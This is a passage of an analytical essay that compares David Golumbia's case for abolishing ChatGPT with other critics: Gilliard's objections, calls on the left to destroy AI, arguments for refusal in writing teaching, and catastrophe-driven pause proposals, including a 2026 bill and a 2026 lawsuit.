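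The chatbot leaves a patient worse off if she would otherwise see a doctor, but it may help one who would otherwise see nobody, even if it makes mistakes. Gilliard does not deal with the second case. The argument is stronger as a warning about politics, since a cheap substitute gives governments and insurers a reason to stop paying for doctors.

Gilliard's second objection is to Altman's statement that a chatbot should have no politics by default but should adopt a user's politics on request. Gilliard argues that Facebook talked about "community" in much the same way and ended up connecting racists with one another. A chatbot that adopts any user's politics would also have to adopt a fascist's. Developers can make a chatbot refuse some requests, so this too is an objection to a policy more than to the existence of chatbots, and Gilliard ends by calling on people to "build better".

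Others on the left have also used the language of destruction. Truthdig's *Large Language Muddle* calls literature made by machines and owned by corporations an insult to real literature and says that it should be "smashed". In Tech Won't Save Us' *Maybe We Should Destroy AI*, Marx and Ali Alkhatib, a former director of a center for data ethics, discuss why it sometimes makes sense for people to destroy AI systems that are harming them. Alkhatib starts from the difficulty of holding the industry accountable. That argument would justify people acting against a particular system that hurts them, but not against harmless systems. Golumbia's conclusion applies to ChatGPT even for users who have had no trouble with it.

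Responses like these have also drawn criticism from within the humanities. *Generative Theories, Pretrained Responses*, an essay in the Modern Language Association's journal PMLA, describes many early reactions to large AI models as either redundant with existing social thought or "manifestly reactionary", and asks scholars to question their defensive reflexes. Golumbia is not known to be among its targets. The charge of redundancy would have some basis in his case, since he had held his view of the technology industry for years before ChatGPT, but an old argument can still apply to a new product. The charge of being reactionary would have been harder for him to accept, because he spent much of his career finding right-wing politics in people who did not think they held such views.

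### Refusal in the teaching of writing

Writing scholars use "refusal" to mean a reasoned decision not to use or adopt generative AI. A teacher or university can refuse ChatGPT in this sense while others continue to use it. Golumbia went further and argued that it should not exist.

Universities often say that they want students to use AI "critically". In a paper that began as a talk in May 2025, Jennifer Sano-Franchini argues that the word has become too loose, because it now covers checking a chatbot's answers for errors or writing a better prompt. Ordinary users already do these things, and people hardly need a degree program to learn a product designed for non-experts. Being critical in the older sense, which comes from the Frankfurt School of social theory, would mean asking who built the technology, whose labor and land it uses, and why anyone should take its adoption for granted. Sano-Franchini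 therefore doubts that a policy that makes AI compulsory could count as critical.

The argument about prompts is good and undercuts the common claim that students need AI lessons to be employable. It is weaker against teachers who want students to understand how the systems fail. Sano-Franchini cites Danielle DeVasto and Zsuzsanna Palmer's study of a business-writing course, in which students who worked with ChatGPT were less likely to notice and fix the faults in its text. That could be a reason to keep ChatGPT out of the course or, equally, to teach the faults first.

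Sano-Franchini also doubts that a future full of generative AI is inevitable, but some of the reasons given have not held up. The claim that the technologies "are not improving" was wrong when the proceedings came out in 2026. OpenAI's losses, another of the reasons, concern one company's finances and are little evidence of whether people will keep using chatbots. But the case for refusal doesn't depend on the technology working badly, since a writing teacher who wants students to learn to write has, if anything, more reason to refuse a machine that writes well.

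*Failures of "AI" Promise*, on the blog A Future Worth Thinking About, goes beyond the classroom and raises the question of whether people should make AI tools at all, but its practical proposals are more regulation and better standards. Like Golumbia, the critics here raise this question, but most of them recommend something milder than he did.

### Danger to humanity

People who wanted to stop AI because they feared a catastrophe had quite different reasons from Golumbia's. Aaronson wrote in early 2023 that people kept contacting him to say that OpenAI was risking the future of humanity. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. That pause would not have applied to ChatGPT, the existing system that Golumbia objected to.

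Two efforts in 2026 follow the same reasoning. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw AI far more capable than people and pause the development of advanced AI. In November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings about the threat to humanity.

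If someone proved that AI could never endanger humanity, most of the case for these measures would disappear, but Golumbia's case would be unaffected. Someone who is terrified of superintelligence can also use ChatGPT every day without contradicting themselves. The two groups have often distrusted each other as well. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) counts warnings about the end of civilization among the hyped language that followed ChatGPT's release, and critics who consider chatbots bullshit generators naturally suspect that such warnings make the product look more impressive. That suspicion was easier to hold in 2023 than after three more years of rapid progress.

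The Sanders bill is closer to Golumbia on who should decide. It would have a legislature rule that a technology should not exist, and Golumbia had listed outright abolition among the powers democracies should have.
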